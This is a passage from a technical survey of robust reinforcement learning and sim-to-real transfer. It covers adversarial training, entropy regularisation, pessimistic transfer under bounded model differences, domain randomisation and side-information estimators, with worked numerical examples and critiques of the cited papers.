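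Adversarial training provides no certificate inside the set either. In theory the game has an equilibrium at which the first agent's return is the best robust value, but nothing ensures that alternating training reaches it. The return against a trained adversary is only an upper bound on the first agent's robust value, since a better adversary might do more damage. Strengthening the adversary isn't a safe remedy. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that a strong enough adversary can make the task impossible.

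Training against an adversary also improved performance without disturbances. The best RARL policy for the two-legged walker scored 5,854 in the undisturbed environment, compared with 5,418 for the best ordinary policy. No policy can beat the optimal one for that environment, so ordinary training must have stopped short of the optimum, and adversarial training got closer. Part of RARL's advantage in the altered environments may therefore come from better optimisation rather than robustness.

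### Entropy and perturbed rewards

Many standard algorithms, including SAC, reward a policy for acting unpredictably. They add $\tau H(\pi)$ to the reward at each step, where $H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ is the entropy of the policy and $\tau$ is the temperature. Entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, $\ln A$, if it picks all $A$ actions equally often. Rewarding entropy is equivalent to penalising the KL divergence from the uniform policy $\pi_0$, because the two objectives differ only by the constant $\tau\ln A$.

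Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that this penalty protects against a set of altered rewards. For a single decision, it works out as

$$\min_{r'\in\mathcal R}\sum_a\pi(a)\,r'(a)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad
\mathcal R=\Big\{r':\ \frac1A\sum_a e^{(r(a)-r'(a))/\tau}\le1\Big\}.$$

Suppose two actions have rewards of 2 and 1 and the temperature is 1. The best regularised policy takes the better action 73% of the time and earns 1.73 on average. The worst rewards in the set make both actions worth 1.62, so the policy is guaranteed that amount. Always taking the better action earns 2 if the original rewards are correct but guarantees only 1.31.

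The temperature $\tau$ sets the size of $\mathcal R$. The reward of any one action can fall by at most $\tau\ln A$. For two actions, this limit is 0.69 at a temperature of 1 and 0.07 at a temperature of 0.1. If one action's reward falls, another's has to rise, so $\mathcal R$ contains no change that lowers the average reward of the actions.

Brekelmans and colleagues prove the corresponding guarantee for problems with many steps. A policy's return under any reward function in its set is at least as high as the regularised return that the algorithm maximises. This guarantee covers only changes in the reward, but when a robot leaves its simulator, it is usually the physics that changes.

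Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, extend the argument to altered transitions. Their bound requires the algorithm to train on a different reward function. For episodes of $T$ steps with positive rewards, it is

$$\bar r=\frac1T\ln r+H[s'\mid s,a],$$

where the last term is the entropy of the next state. Computing it requires knowledge of the transition probabilities, unless every state is equally random and the term can be dropped.

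Training on the ordinary reward gives a guarantee for a different task. For example, if the algorithm trains on rewards of 1 and 2 in ten-step episodes and the entropy term is constant, the bound applies to a task where the second reward is $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times the first.

The set of transitions grows with the policy's entropy, so a higher temperature enlarges it, but under Eysenbach and Levine's definition it need not contain the training model. In a deterministic environment with four actions, the definition puts the training model at a distance of $\ln4=1.39$ per step from itself, so the set contains it only if the policy chooses actions uniformly at random. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that entropy regularisation may not protect against more standard sets, such as KL balls.

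The two papers disagree about the reward set. According to Eysenbach and Levine, training with an entropy bonus gives no robustness for the reward function used in training, and their plots suggest that a higher temperature can reduce robustness. Brekelmans and colleagues reach the opposite conclusions by using KL divergence instead of raw entropy. The formula for $\mathcal R$ supports Brekelmans and colleagues, since the set contains the training reward at every temperature and grows as the temperature rises.

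An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proves that entropy regularisation can solve a robust problem for any set of reward functions, given a suitable training reward. That reward is the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so finding it requires solving the robust problem first.

An entropy bonus can help in practice even where the theory is weak. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated arm to insert a peg into a hole, then searched for the most harmful shift of the hole. Policies trained with and without the bonus both handled small shifts, but only the one trained with it handled shifts of 1.5 and 2 centimetres, because it had learned many routes to the hole and some still worked. In another test, an object was displaced while the arm was pushing it, and only the policy with the highest temperature withstood large disturbances.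 SAC already includes an entropy bonus, so its failure on the Unitree robot shows that a bonus tuned in the usual way may be far from enough.

### One policy for many sets

Generated sets, adversaries and entropy bonuses all commit the policy to one level of caution before deployment. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, instead make the set an input to the policy, like a sensor reading. The same policy can then act boldly when the set is narrow and carefully when it is wide. Their method, SIRSA, also narrows the set while the agent acts:

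1. At the start of an episode, the agent receives a centre and a width for each uncertain parameter.
2. It chooses an action based on the current state and the current set.
3. Several neural networks each predict the true parameters from the recent history.
4. The average prediction becomes the new centre, the standard deviation of the predictions becomes the new width, and the agent returns to step 2.

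For example, if five networks estimate the strength of a robot's movements at 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, the new centre is 1.1 and the new width is 0.06.

Some parameters are harder to identify than others. In one of the tasks, a robot arm has to insert a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box accepts only small pegs, and the farther one accepts all sizes. The arm can measure the strength of its own movements within a few steps, but it can't learn the peg's size without trying to insert it. A good policy should therefore adapt to the movement strength and stay cautious about the peg size. The machine from earlier sections has the same difficulty, since its owner has to risk breakdowns to learn about them.

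SIRSA trains the policy to be cautious by drawing possible parameters from the set, estimating the return under each, and improving the policy only for the fraction with the lowest returns. This objective is less conservative than the robust value. On the peg task, training on the worst half gave better results than training on the worst quarter.

Xie and colleagues tested each policy on 20 new sets and recorded the lowest return among 50 environments sampled from each set. The table shows the averages for SIRSA and three alternatives.

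| Task | One cautious policy for all environments | Policy given the set, no identification | Identification, no extra caution | SIRSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering around an obstacle | 36.3 | 37.1 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| Four-legged robot | 172 | 183 | 174 | 188 |
| Two-legged runner | 2,272 | 3,806 | 3,774 | 4,146 |
| Peg insertion | 43.2 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 83.4 |

Most of the improvement over a single cautious policy comes from giving the policy its uncertainty set as an input. Adding both identification and caution helps further on the last two tasks, but on the first two the differences are about as large as the statistical error. SIRSA had a clearer lead when Xie and colleagues gave the runner the widest possible set. It scored 4,281, compared with 3,619 for the best alternative without access to the true parameters.

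They also gave the agent sets that did not cover the true environment, with each parameter between 1.25 and 2 widths from the centre. Returns fell fastest for policies that relied on the given set. Policies that identified the parameters lost less, because their estimates could move outside the initial set.

This flexibility requires information that a designer may not have. Xie and colleagues need the true parameters of every training environment to train the prediction networks, and an initial set for every new environment. The width of the updated set measures only how much the networks disagree, so it isn't a confidence interval. If the target differs from the simulator in a way that none of the parameters describe, the networks can agree on the wrong values, and the set then narrows around them. All the test environments were simulations built from the same parameters as the training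 environments, so the experiments don't show how often this would happen on a real robot.

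## Transfer when only a bound on the difference is known

The methods in the previous section require the designer to choose a scale, such as a force limit or a temperature, that has no stated relation to the target. *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* instead builds a transfer method on the bounded-uncertainty assumption that the source and target differ by at most a known amount $\Gamma$.

Their learner has no data from the target, $P_0$. It has $K$ source environments, $P_1,\dots,P_K$, from which it can collect plenty of data, and the assumption applies to each of them:

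$$D\big(P_0(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P_k(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\Gamma\quad\text{for every } s,\ a \text{ and } k.$$

One example from Zhang and colleagues is a ride-sharing company expanding to a new city. The company has data from its existing vehicles but none from the new city. Zhang and colleagues call the bound their only assumption, although the target and the sources must also have the same states, actions, rewards and discount.

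### From a bound to a guarantee

A ball of radius $\Gamma$ around any source contains the target, so a policy's robust value over that ball is a lower bound on its value in the target. The robust value is therefore a pessimistic proxy that the learner can compute from source data and maximise in place of the unknown target value.

For example, suppose that running the machine fast breaks it with probability 0.02 in the source, and the owner knows that $\Gamma=0.10$. The breakdown probability in the target is then between 0 and 0.12. Running fast has a robust value of 4.81, and its true value in the target lies between 4.81 and 10.

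Zhang and colleagues train the policy that maximises the proxy and deploy it in the target. Write $V_0(\pi)$ for a policy's value in the target, $f(\pi)$ for the proxy, $\pi^*$ for the best policy in the target and $\pi_f$ for the policy with the highest proxy. The loss from deploying $\pi_f$ is

$$\begin{aligned}
V_0(\pi^*)-V_0(\pi_f)&=\big[V_0(\pi^*)-f(\pi^*)\big]+\big[f(\pi^*)-f(\pi_f)\big]+\big[f(\pi_f)-V_0(\pi_f)\big]\\
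&\le V_0(\pi^*)-f(\pi^*)\\
&\le \max_\pi\big[V_0(\pi)-f(\pi)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\pi_f$ maximises $f$, and the last one is at most zero because the proxy never exceeds the true value. So the loss is at most the proxy's largest shortfall.

Zhang and colleagues state the result in this last form, but the line above it is stronger. The guarantee depends only on how far the proxy is below the true return for the target's best policy, so the proxy can be far too low for bad policies without weakening it. If the machine's true breakdown probability is 0.02, the best policy is to run it fast, which returns 8.47. The proxy for running it fast is 4.81, so the lemma allows a loss of up to 3.66. The owner runs the machine carefully instead and loses 2.47 relative to the best policy.

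### How much a given bound guarantees

How large the shortfall can be depends on $\Gamma$. The simulation lemma, a standard result by Kearns and Singh (2002), limits how much a policy's value can change when the transition model changes. Let $P'$ be the worst model in the ball for some policy. Both $P'$ and the target are within $\Gamma$ of the source, so in total variation they are at most $2\Gamma$ apart. Subtracting the policy's Bellman equations for the two models gives

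$$V_0(s)-V'(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P_0(s')-P'(s')\big]V_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}P'(s')\big[V_0(s')-V'(s')\big],$$

where $P_0(s')$ and $P'(s')$ are the probabilities of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Moving $2\Gamma$ of probability therefore changes the first sum by at most $2\Gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The second sum is at most $\Delta$, the largest difference between $V_0$ and $V'$ in any state. Hence $\Delta\le 2\gamma\Gamma/(1-\gamma)+\gamma\Delta$, and

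$$\text{shortfall}\le\frac{2\gamma\Gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

No policy can lose more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is uninformative once $\Gamma$ reaches $(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$. This threshold is about 0.026 for a discount of 0.95 and about 0.005 for a discount of 0.99.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the problem to the way the standard proof adds up errors. It lets the two models disagree about a fresh share of probability at every step, and over a long horizon these shares add up to more than 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, which is the probability that the two models still place in the same states. In the present case, at least a fraction $1-2\Gamma$ of the overlap survives each step, so it shrinks towards zero but never below it. For $\Gamma$ up to one half, this gives

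$$\text{shortfall}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-2\Gamma)}.$$

This bound always stays below the highest possible return, and the machine example attains it. With a discount of 0.9, a source breakdown probability of 0.10 and $\Gamma=0.10$, the worst breakdown probability is 0.20 and the robust value of fast running is 3.57. If the machine never breaks in the target, the value of fast running is 10. The shortfall is 6.43, which equals this bound, whereas the simpler bound is 18.

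Lobel and Parr also bound the loss of an ordinary policy that is optimal for a single source and ignores $\Gamma$. The loss is at most twice the largest error in evaluating any one policy. Since the source is within $\Gamma$ of the target, the simpler bound is again $2\gamma\Gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. The table compares the bounds for a discount of 0.95, where the highest possible return is 20.

| $\Gamma$ | Simpler bound, either policy | Sharper bound, pessimistic policy | Sharper bound, ordinary policy |
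|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.026 | 19.8 | 9.9 | 13.2 |
| 0.1 | 76 | 15.8 | 26.2 |

For small $\Gamma$, pessimism hardly improves the guarantee on the loss. Its main benefit is a guarantee on the return. The pessimistic policy has the highest worst-case return over the ball, and the learner can compute this value before deployment.

Actual losses can be far smaller than any of these bounds, because a shortfall causes a loss only if it changes which policy looks best. With a source breakdown probability of 0.02 and $\Gamma=0.05$, the proxy for fast running is 6.13, still above the 6 from careful running, so the owner chooses fast running. If the target's breakdown probability is also 0.02, the shortfall is 2.34, but fast running is the best policy there and the owner loses nothing.

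The derivation also assumes that states can differ in value by as much as $1/(1-\gamma)$. In many tasks the agent can recover from a bad state within a few steps, so the differences are much smaller. If state values in the target differ by at most 2, the simpler bound at a discount of 0.95 and $\Gamma=0.026$ falls from 19.8 to 2.0.

By contrast, differences in reward can add to the loss. If the target's rewards differ from the source's by up to $\epsilon_R$ per step, then by the simulation lemma this can add as much as $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ to the error in a policy's value. At a discount of 0.95, a reward error of 0.05 per step can add as much as 1. No ball of transition models accounts for this error.

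### What the word "bounded" adds

Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so a bound of $\Gamma=1$ assumes nothing. Zhang and colleagues recommend this value when no information about similarity is available. They accept that it is overly conservative but say it still avoids decisions with severe consequences.

At $\Gamma=1$, nature can move the agent to the worst state after every step, whatever the agent does. This is the most extreme form of worst-path planning, because nature may even use transitions that never happen in any source. Future returns no longer depend on the agent's actions, so the robust policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If $\Gamma=1$ applies to both ways of running the machine, fast running has a robust value of 1 and careful running 0.6, so the owner runs the machine fast. In a target where fast running breaks it with probability 0.5, the owner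 earns 1.82 instead of 6. The fallback can therefore prevent only harm that shows up immediately in the reward.

Values of $\Gamma$ somewhat below 1 have a similar effect. In Lobel and Parr's worst case, an error in the transition model acts like a lower discount. If nature can send the agent to a state with zero value with probability $\Gamma$ at each step, the effective discount is $\gamma(1-\Gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $\Gamma=0.8$, the effective discount is 0.19, so rewards more than a step or two away hardly count.

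KL divergence has no upper limit, so setting any finite bound on it means assuming that the target never produces an outcome the source rules out. If the machine never breaks in the source, a single breakdown in the target would disprove the assumption, whether the bound was 0.1 or 1,000.

To combine a total variation bound with a restriction on possible outcomes, a designer has to assume the restriction separately. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in a simulated clinical task. Its target changes the probabilities of the source's transitions without making any impossible transition possible, and the paper then measures the change in total variation.

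It also matters whether the learner knows the bound or only assumes that one exists. In total variation a bound always exists, so the learner gains nothing by assuming one. If the learner knows that a KL bound is finite but not how large it is, it can at least rule out certain transitions. But without a number, the only radius sure to cover the target is one that allows every remaining possibility. The guarantee for the ordinary policy still holds whatever $\Gamma$ turns out to be, but nobody can calculate the guaranteed return in advance.

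Zhang and colleagues suggest getting $\Gamma$ from domain experts or from a small amount of target data. More target data could justify a smaller $\Gamma$ or a different centre for the uncertainty sets. *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information* (2026), for example, centres its sets on an estimate of the target.

### Combining several sources

With several sources, the target lies in every ball, so each source gives its own lower bound on a policy's return. Zhang and colleagues combine them inside the Bellman equation. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, and let $T_kQ(s,a)$ be its robust Bellman update when nature chooses from the ball around source $k$. They define two combined updates, called the averaged operator and the minimal pessimism operator. The second takes a maximum:

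$$T_{\text{avg}}Q(s,a)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}T_kQ(s,a),\qquad T_{\max}Q(s,a)=\max_k T_kQ(s,a).$$

Both are contractions, so repeating either one leads to a unique solution. Both solutions are pessimistic. The target belongs to every ball, so for any guess at the values, no $T_kQ(s,a)$ exceeds the update that the true target would give, and neither does their average or maximum. If both computations start from the same guess, the learner's values therefore stay at or below those computed with the true target after every update.

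For the machine, take sources with breakdown probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10 and let $\Gamma=0.10$. Assume again that careful running never breaks it.

| Proxy for fast running | Worst breakdown probability used | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Source at 0.02 alone | 0.12 | 4.81 |
| Source at 0.10 alone | 0.20 | 3.57 |
| Averaged operator | 0.16 | 4.10 |
| Maximum operator | 0.12 | 4.81 |

The maximum operator can give a better guarantee than any single source because it chooses a source separately for each state and action. Suppose a delivery has two stages. One source has failure probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10 for the two stages, and the other has the same probabilities in reverse order. With $\Gamma=0.10$, either source alone guarantees a success probability of $0.88\times0.80=0.704$. The maximum operator uses the better bound for each stage and guarantees $0.88\times0.88=0.774$.

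Averaging sources can cause negative transfer, which means that adding a source makes the policy worse in the target. With the same two machine sources but $\Gamma=0.05$, the target's breakdown probability must lie between 0.05 and 0.07. Using only the source at 0.02, the owner computes a proxy of 6.13 for fast running and correctly prefers it to careful running. Averaging in the source at 0.10 lowers the proxy to 5.03, so the owner runs the machine carefully and loses between 0.13 and 0.90. The maximum operator keeps the proxy at 6.13 and avoids this loss.

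The lemma shows only that the guarantee improves, and the policy can still get worse. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the maximum operator avoids negative transfer in general, and that a higher proxy value "directly translates into better performance". For example, suppose $\Gamma=0.08$ also applies to careful running, because the owner is no longer sure that it is safe. In the target, fast running breaks the machine with probability 0.10 and careful running never does, so fast running is worth 5.26 and careful running is worth 6.

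With a single source at 0.18, the proxies are 2.99 for fast running and 3.49 for careful running, so the owner correctly chooses careful running. Adding a source at 0.02 raises the proxy for fast running to 5.26 and leaves the other at 3.49. The owner then switches to fast running, which raises the guaranteed return from 3.49 to 5.26 but lowers the actual return from 6 to 5.26.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that sources with higher robust values are more similar to the target. In this example both sources are equally far from the target, and the maximum operator picks the one with fewer breakdowns. With a common $\Gamma$, the operator always picks the source that looks best, which is the right choice for a lower bound as long as $\Gamma$ is valid for that source. If the learner knows a separate bound for each source, closeness to the target can also affect the choice. For example, a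 source with a breakdown probability of 0.10 and a bound of 0.01 gives a better proxy for fast running than one with a probability of 0.02 and a bound of 0.10, because its worst breakdown probability is 0.11 instead of 0.12.

The intersection of all the balls also contains the target, and its robust value is at least as high as the maximum operator's. Zhang and colleagues prefer the operators because they let the sources keep their data private. Each source updates its own table of $Q$ values for several steps. A central server then combines the tables and sends the result back, without seeing a transition model or raw data. When a version of the averaging algorithm learns directly from samples, its sampling error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{TK}$ after $T$ steps with $K$ sources, so four times as many sources halve it. This is the error in estimating the proxy and doesn't include the gap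 between the proxy and the target.

Noise also makes the maximum too optimistic. Suppose two sources would both give an update of exactly 5, but each estimate is 4 or 6 with equal probability. The higher of the two is 5.5 on average, so the proxy may no longer be a lower bound. Zhang and colleagues correct this with multi-level Monte Carlo, a technique that compares the maximum from a full batch of samples with the maxima from its two halves to estimate the bias. (The formula in their appendix takes the highest single sample, where it should first average each source's samples. As printed, it would make the estimate more optimistic.)

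### Experiments with a known gap

In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, a robot collects empty cans and has a high or low battery. It either searches for a can or waits for someone to bring one. A successful search earns a high reward, a failed one drains the battery completely and brings a large penalty, and waiting earns a small reward. In the target, a search succeeds with probability 0.1 at either battery level. In the seven sources, they drew the probability from between 0.85 and 0.9, and they set the radius to 0.8.

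A search has two outcomes, so the total variation distance between a source and the target is the difference in success probability. This distance lies between 0.75 and 0.8, and the radius is just large enough to include the target. Policies trained without robustness choose to search at both battery levels. The pessimistic policies tend to wait, and their return in the target is 195% higher than that of the non-robust policies.

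In a second experiment, the manager of a computer cluster either starts each new task immediately or queues it. Starting a task can overload the cluster, and starting one while it is overloaded can fill it completely, after which it earns nothing more. The probabilities of these events are 0.9 in the target and between 0.1 and 0.15 in the sources. As before, the radius is 0.8, exactly enough to cover the target. The pessimistic policies had a 183% higher return than the non-robust ones.

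Zhang and colleagues then let the target itself change and recorded each policy's worst return within a small ball around it.

| Task | Radius of the ball around the target | Pessimistic policies | Non-robust policies | Policy trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can-collecting robot | 0.01 | 134.5 | 53.5 | 148.3 |
| Can-collecting robot | 0.1 | 55.2 | 47.6 | 67.8 |
| Computer cluster | 0.01 | 224.1 | 92.9 | 253.3 |
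| Computer cluster | 0.1 | 92.0 | 82.8 | 118.6 |

The averaged and maximum operators scored the same in every row, so these tests can't tell them apart.

The design of both experiments strongly favours pessimism. For the robot, the worst success probability in the balls is between 0.05 and 0.1, close to the true value of 0.1, so the pessimistic learner plans for nearly the right search model. In both tasks the target is far worse than every source, in exactly the direction the worst case assumes. Neither experiment includes a target that resembles the sources, where waiting or queueing would give up return unnecessarily.

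Zhang and colleagues also compared their methods with two existing robust methods on the can-collecting task. At a radius of 0.01 around the target, a method with an adversary that disturbs the agent's actions scored 61.1, and the method of Panaganti and Kalathil scored 53.9, hardly more than the non-robust policies. A single-source method with a radius of 0.8 would face almost the same worst case as the new methods, so Panaganti and Kalathil's method probably used a smaller radius. If so, the comparison shows the benefit of knowing $\Gamma$ more than the benefit of the new operators.

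A more realistic test was vehicle routing with customer requests that arrive during the day. The pessimistic methods produced average routes of 4.01, compared with 4.53 for domain randomisation and 5.20 for a single source, and their planned routes changed less. Zhang and colleagues give no radius for this task, so it is unclear whether the uncertainty set covered the target.

In a frozen-lake test of negative transfer, three sources were at total variation distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.3 from the target. The maximum operator performed better than averaging, which gave the distant source the same weight as the others. The reported result was the same on a pole-balancing task whose sources had different pole lengths.

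### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation, the most common alternative, trains a policy on many simulator settings and maximises its average return. If $\nu$ is the distribution from which the designer draws simulators $M$, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{M\sim\nu}\big[V_M(\pi)\big].$$

The average return over the sources, which domain randomisation maximises, can be higher or lower than the return in the target. With the machine's sources at 0.02 and 0.10, fast running has returns of 8.47 and 5.26, an average of 6.87, so domain randomisation runs the machine fast. The pessimistic methods with $\Gamma=0.10$ run it carefully. The target's breakdown probability can be anything from 0 to 0.12, and fast running is better whenever it is below 0.074. Compared with careful running, fast running gains at most 4, when the machine never breaks, and loses at most 1.19, when the probability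 is 0.12. Zhang and colleagues concede that domain randomisation can win when the knowledge used to build the set is inaccurate. It can also win when $\Gamma$ is correct, because the worst case within the bound may be unlikely.

Domain randomisation has guarantees under certain conditions. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the target is one of the simulators in the randomised class and that, in every simulator, the agent can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. The policy must also have memory, so that its actions can depend on everything it has seen in the current episode.

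A policy with memory can identify its environment. In the earlier three-state example, an agent that remembered its first result could identify $p$ when $p$ was either 0 or 1. With less extreme probabilities, it needs a few more trials, but the reward lost in them hardly grows with the length of the episode.

Chen and colleagues turn this idea into a bound. Suppose some policy loses at most $C$ in each of $M$ equally likely simulators, compared with the best policy for that simulator. Domain randomisation maximises the average return, so the average loss of its policy is also at most $C$, and that policy's losses over all the simulators add up to at most $MC$. No loss can be negative, so the loss in any one simulator, including the target, is at most $MC$. An algorithm that learns while it acts can serve as the policy with a small $C$.

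For episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the worst possible loss is $H$. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss of domain randomisation grows only as

$$D\sqrt{M^3H\ln(MH)},$$

so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. If every two simulators differ clearly for at least one state and action, the loss grows only as a power of $\ln H$. Without such a difference, no policy can avoid a loss of order $\sqrt{DMH}$ in the worst case.

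The machine violates the second condition, because it never works again once broken. Suppose fast running never breaks it in one simulator and breaks it with probability 0.5 in the other. The policy can find out which simulator it is in only by risking a permanent breakdown. In a long episode, the policy with the best average return runs the machine carefully until shortly before the end, and loses about 0.4 per step if the machine was unbreakable. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss can be proportional to $H$ when this condition fails. Pessimism doesn't prevent this, since any policy for this machine has a loss of order $H$ in one of the two simulators, but a pessimistic learner does have a known lower bound on its return.

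Real simulators usually have continuous parameters, so the class is infinite. The guarantee then requires that a policy's value change smoothly between simulators close to the target, and the main term of the bound is divided by the probability that randomisation draws one of these simulators. If the target has six parameters and the close simulators cover a tenth of each range, this probability is one in a million and the main term is a million times larger. Wider ranges are more likely to include the target but weaken the guarantee, much as a larger $\Gamma$ does for the pessimistic methods. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) criticises uniform randomisation for ignoring target data and uses such data to concentrate the distribution on plausible simulators.

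These conditions affect how to read the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. On the can-collecting and cluster tasks, their domain-randomisation baseline averaged over sources that were all unlike the target, and its policy had no memory, while the pessimistic methods had a radius that covered the target exactly. A fairer comparison would randomise over the whole ball and give the policy memory, so that both methods could use the same knowledge of $\Gamma$.

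## Narrowing the bound with target data and side information

If the target's breakdown probability is known only to be within 0.10 of the source's 0.02, the owner has to run the machine carefully. Data from the target, or knowledge of how the two environments are related, can change this decision.

### Moving the centre

A ball limits how much probability can move, but not where it goes. Suppose a simulator always takes a warehouse robot to the cell straight ahead, while on the real floor the robot drifts into the next lane 30% of the time. Both cells are worth 10, and a nearby stairwell is worth 0. The total variation distance between the simulator and the real floor is 0.3, so a ball around the simulator needs a radius of 0.3 to include the real floor. That ball also contains a model in which the robot falls down the stairs 30% of the time. The guaranteed average is therefore 7, although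 the average on the real floor is 10.

Suppose a few trial runs give an estimate of 27% for the drift and zero for a fall. This estimate is 0.03 from the truth, so a ball of radius 0.05 around it covers the real floor and guarantees 9.5.

In *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information*, Akram Awad, Shihab Ahmed and colleagues turn this idea into a method. Their learner has a fixed set of transitions from the target and can't collect more. For each state and action, it counts how often each next state followed, $N(s,a,s')$, and picks the distribution that makes these counts most probable:

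$$\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\arg\max_{q}\ \sum_{s'}N(s,a,s')\ln q(s')\quad\text{subject to the side information.}$$

Without side information, the estimate is the observed frequencies. If the data contain no examples of a state-action pair, the learner falls back on the source model or a uniform distribution. It then puts a total variation ball around the estimate and runs robust value iteration.

### Four kinds of side information

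The simplest constraint is a bound on the distance to the source, $D(q,P_s)\le d$, in total variation or Wasserstein distance, where $P_s$ is the source's distribution for the same state and action. If one of the machine's first five target trials ends in a breakdown, the observed frequency is 0.20. With $d=0.10$, the estimator returns 0.12, the highest value the bound allows.

A moment bound limits the difference in an average. For a feature $\phi$ of the next state, such as speed or energy, it requires

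$$\big|\mathbb E_q[\phi]-\mathbb E_{P_s}[\phi]\big|\le\beta.$$

Suppose a push leaves a cart moving at 0, 1 or 2 metres per second. The average is 1 in the simulator, and engineers know that the real average differs from this by at most 0.1. In five real trials, the cart moves at 1 metre per second three times and at 2 twice, for an average of 1.4. The estimator returns probabilities of 0.12, 0.66 and 0.22, which average 1.1. It gives some probability to 0 metres per second, which never occurred in the trials, because ruling that speed out would require cutting the probability of 2 metres per second to 0.10 to keep the average at 1.1, and that would fit the trials less well.

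A density-ratio bound limits how much more frequent any outcome can become: $q(s')\le B\,P_s(s')$. If service records show that humid air makes breakdowns at most three times as frequent, the machine's breakdown probability is at most 0.06, and fast running guarantees 6.49 without any target trials. The total variation bound of 0.10 is much weaker here because it allows breakdowns to become six times as frequent. But a ratio of 3 places no limit on an outcome whose source probability is one half. The density-ratio bound also excludes every outcome that never happens in the source. When this is a concern, Awad and colleagues first add small artificial counts to the source model.

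The last kind of side information is that the source and target share some parameters. Awad and colleagues describe the next state with a softmax model,

$$P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{e^{\theta^\top\phi(s')}}{\sum_{x}e^{\theta^\top\phi(x)}},$$

and fix the shared coordinates of $\theta$ at their source values. The target data then only have to determine the other $d_0$ coordinates. Their physical example is a robot whose geometry stays the same while its payload or motor strength changes. However, the coordinates of a softmax model are not physical quantities, and a change in payload could alter all of them.

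Parameters can also be shared between parts of the target. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, consider a rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. A command arrives with probability $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2$. The coefficients $v_1$ and $v_2$ are known and depend on the rover's position, while the channel reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are unknown but the same everywhere. A confidence interval at one position therefore restricts the probabilities at all the others. If data show that $\theta_1$ is between 0.8 and 0.9 and $\theta_2$ is between 0.6 and 0.8, the probability at a position where both coefficients are one half must be between 0.70 and 0.85, even if the rover has never been there.

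Schnitzer and colleagues prove that if the individual intervals all hold with probability $1-\delta$, the combined set also contains the truth with that probability. The proof assumes that the formula linking the positions is correct. Because the set is not rectangular, exact planning is NP-hard in general, so they plan with larger sets that are easier to handle, which loses some precision but keeps the guarantee. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also builds known structure into the uncertainty set, but for a learner with no target data.

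### What the estimate guarantees

The theorems of Awad and colleagues depend on the estimate's largest error, $\delta_n$. This is the greatest total variation distance between the estimated and true target distributions for any state and action, given $n$ target samples of each. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best robust policy for balls of radius $R$ around the estimate, and $\pi^*$ the best one for balls of the same radius around the true target. If $V_R$ is the worst-case value over the balls around the true target, then in every state

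$$V_R^{\pi^*}-V_R^{\hat\pi}\ \le\ \frac{4\,\delta_n}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With a discount of 0.9, the right side is $400\,\delta_n$. No loss can exceed 10, so the bound is informative only if $\delta_n$ is below 0.025. The bound could be half as large, because the proof allows for twice the largest effect that shifting $\delta_n$ of probability can have on an average.

Side information alone doesn't guarantee a good estimate. If the estimate and the target both lie within $d$ of the source, they can be $2d$ apart, while the source is at most $d$ from the target. Suppose the machine's true breakdown probability in the target is 0.03. Five trials include at least one breakdown 14% of the time, in which case the estimate with $d=0.10$ is 0.12. Its error is 0.09, compared with 0.01 for the source. With enough samples, the estimate converges to the truth under any of the four constraints, provided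 the constraint is correct and leaves some room around the true model.

Awad and colleagues give an explicit radius only for shared parameters. They assume that the true target belongs to the softmax family, that its shared coordinates really equal the source's, and that changing the parameters by a total of $x$ changes each distribution by at most $Lx$ in total variation. The radius

$$R_n=L\,C_0\sqrt{\frac{d_0}{n}}$$

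then covers the target with a chosen probability, and the loss in worst-case value is at most $R_n/(1-\gamma)^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem gives no value for the constant $C_0$, so a user can't calculate the radius from it. An appendix gives a different rate, $d_0/\sqrt n$, which fits better with an assumption that adds up the errors of all the coordinates. By the first formula, halving the number of free parameters halves the number of samples needed for a given radius. By the second, it cuts the number to a quarter.

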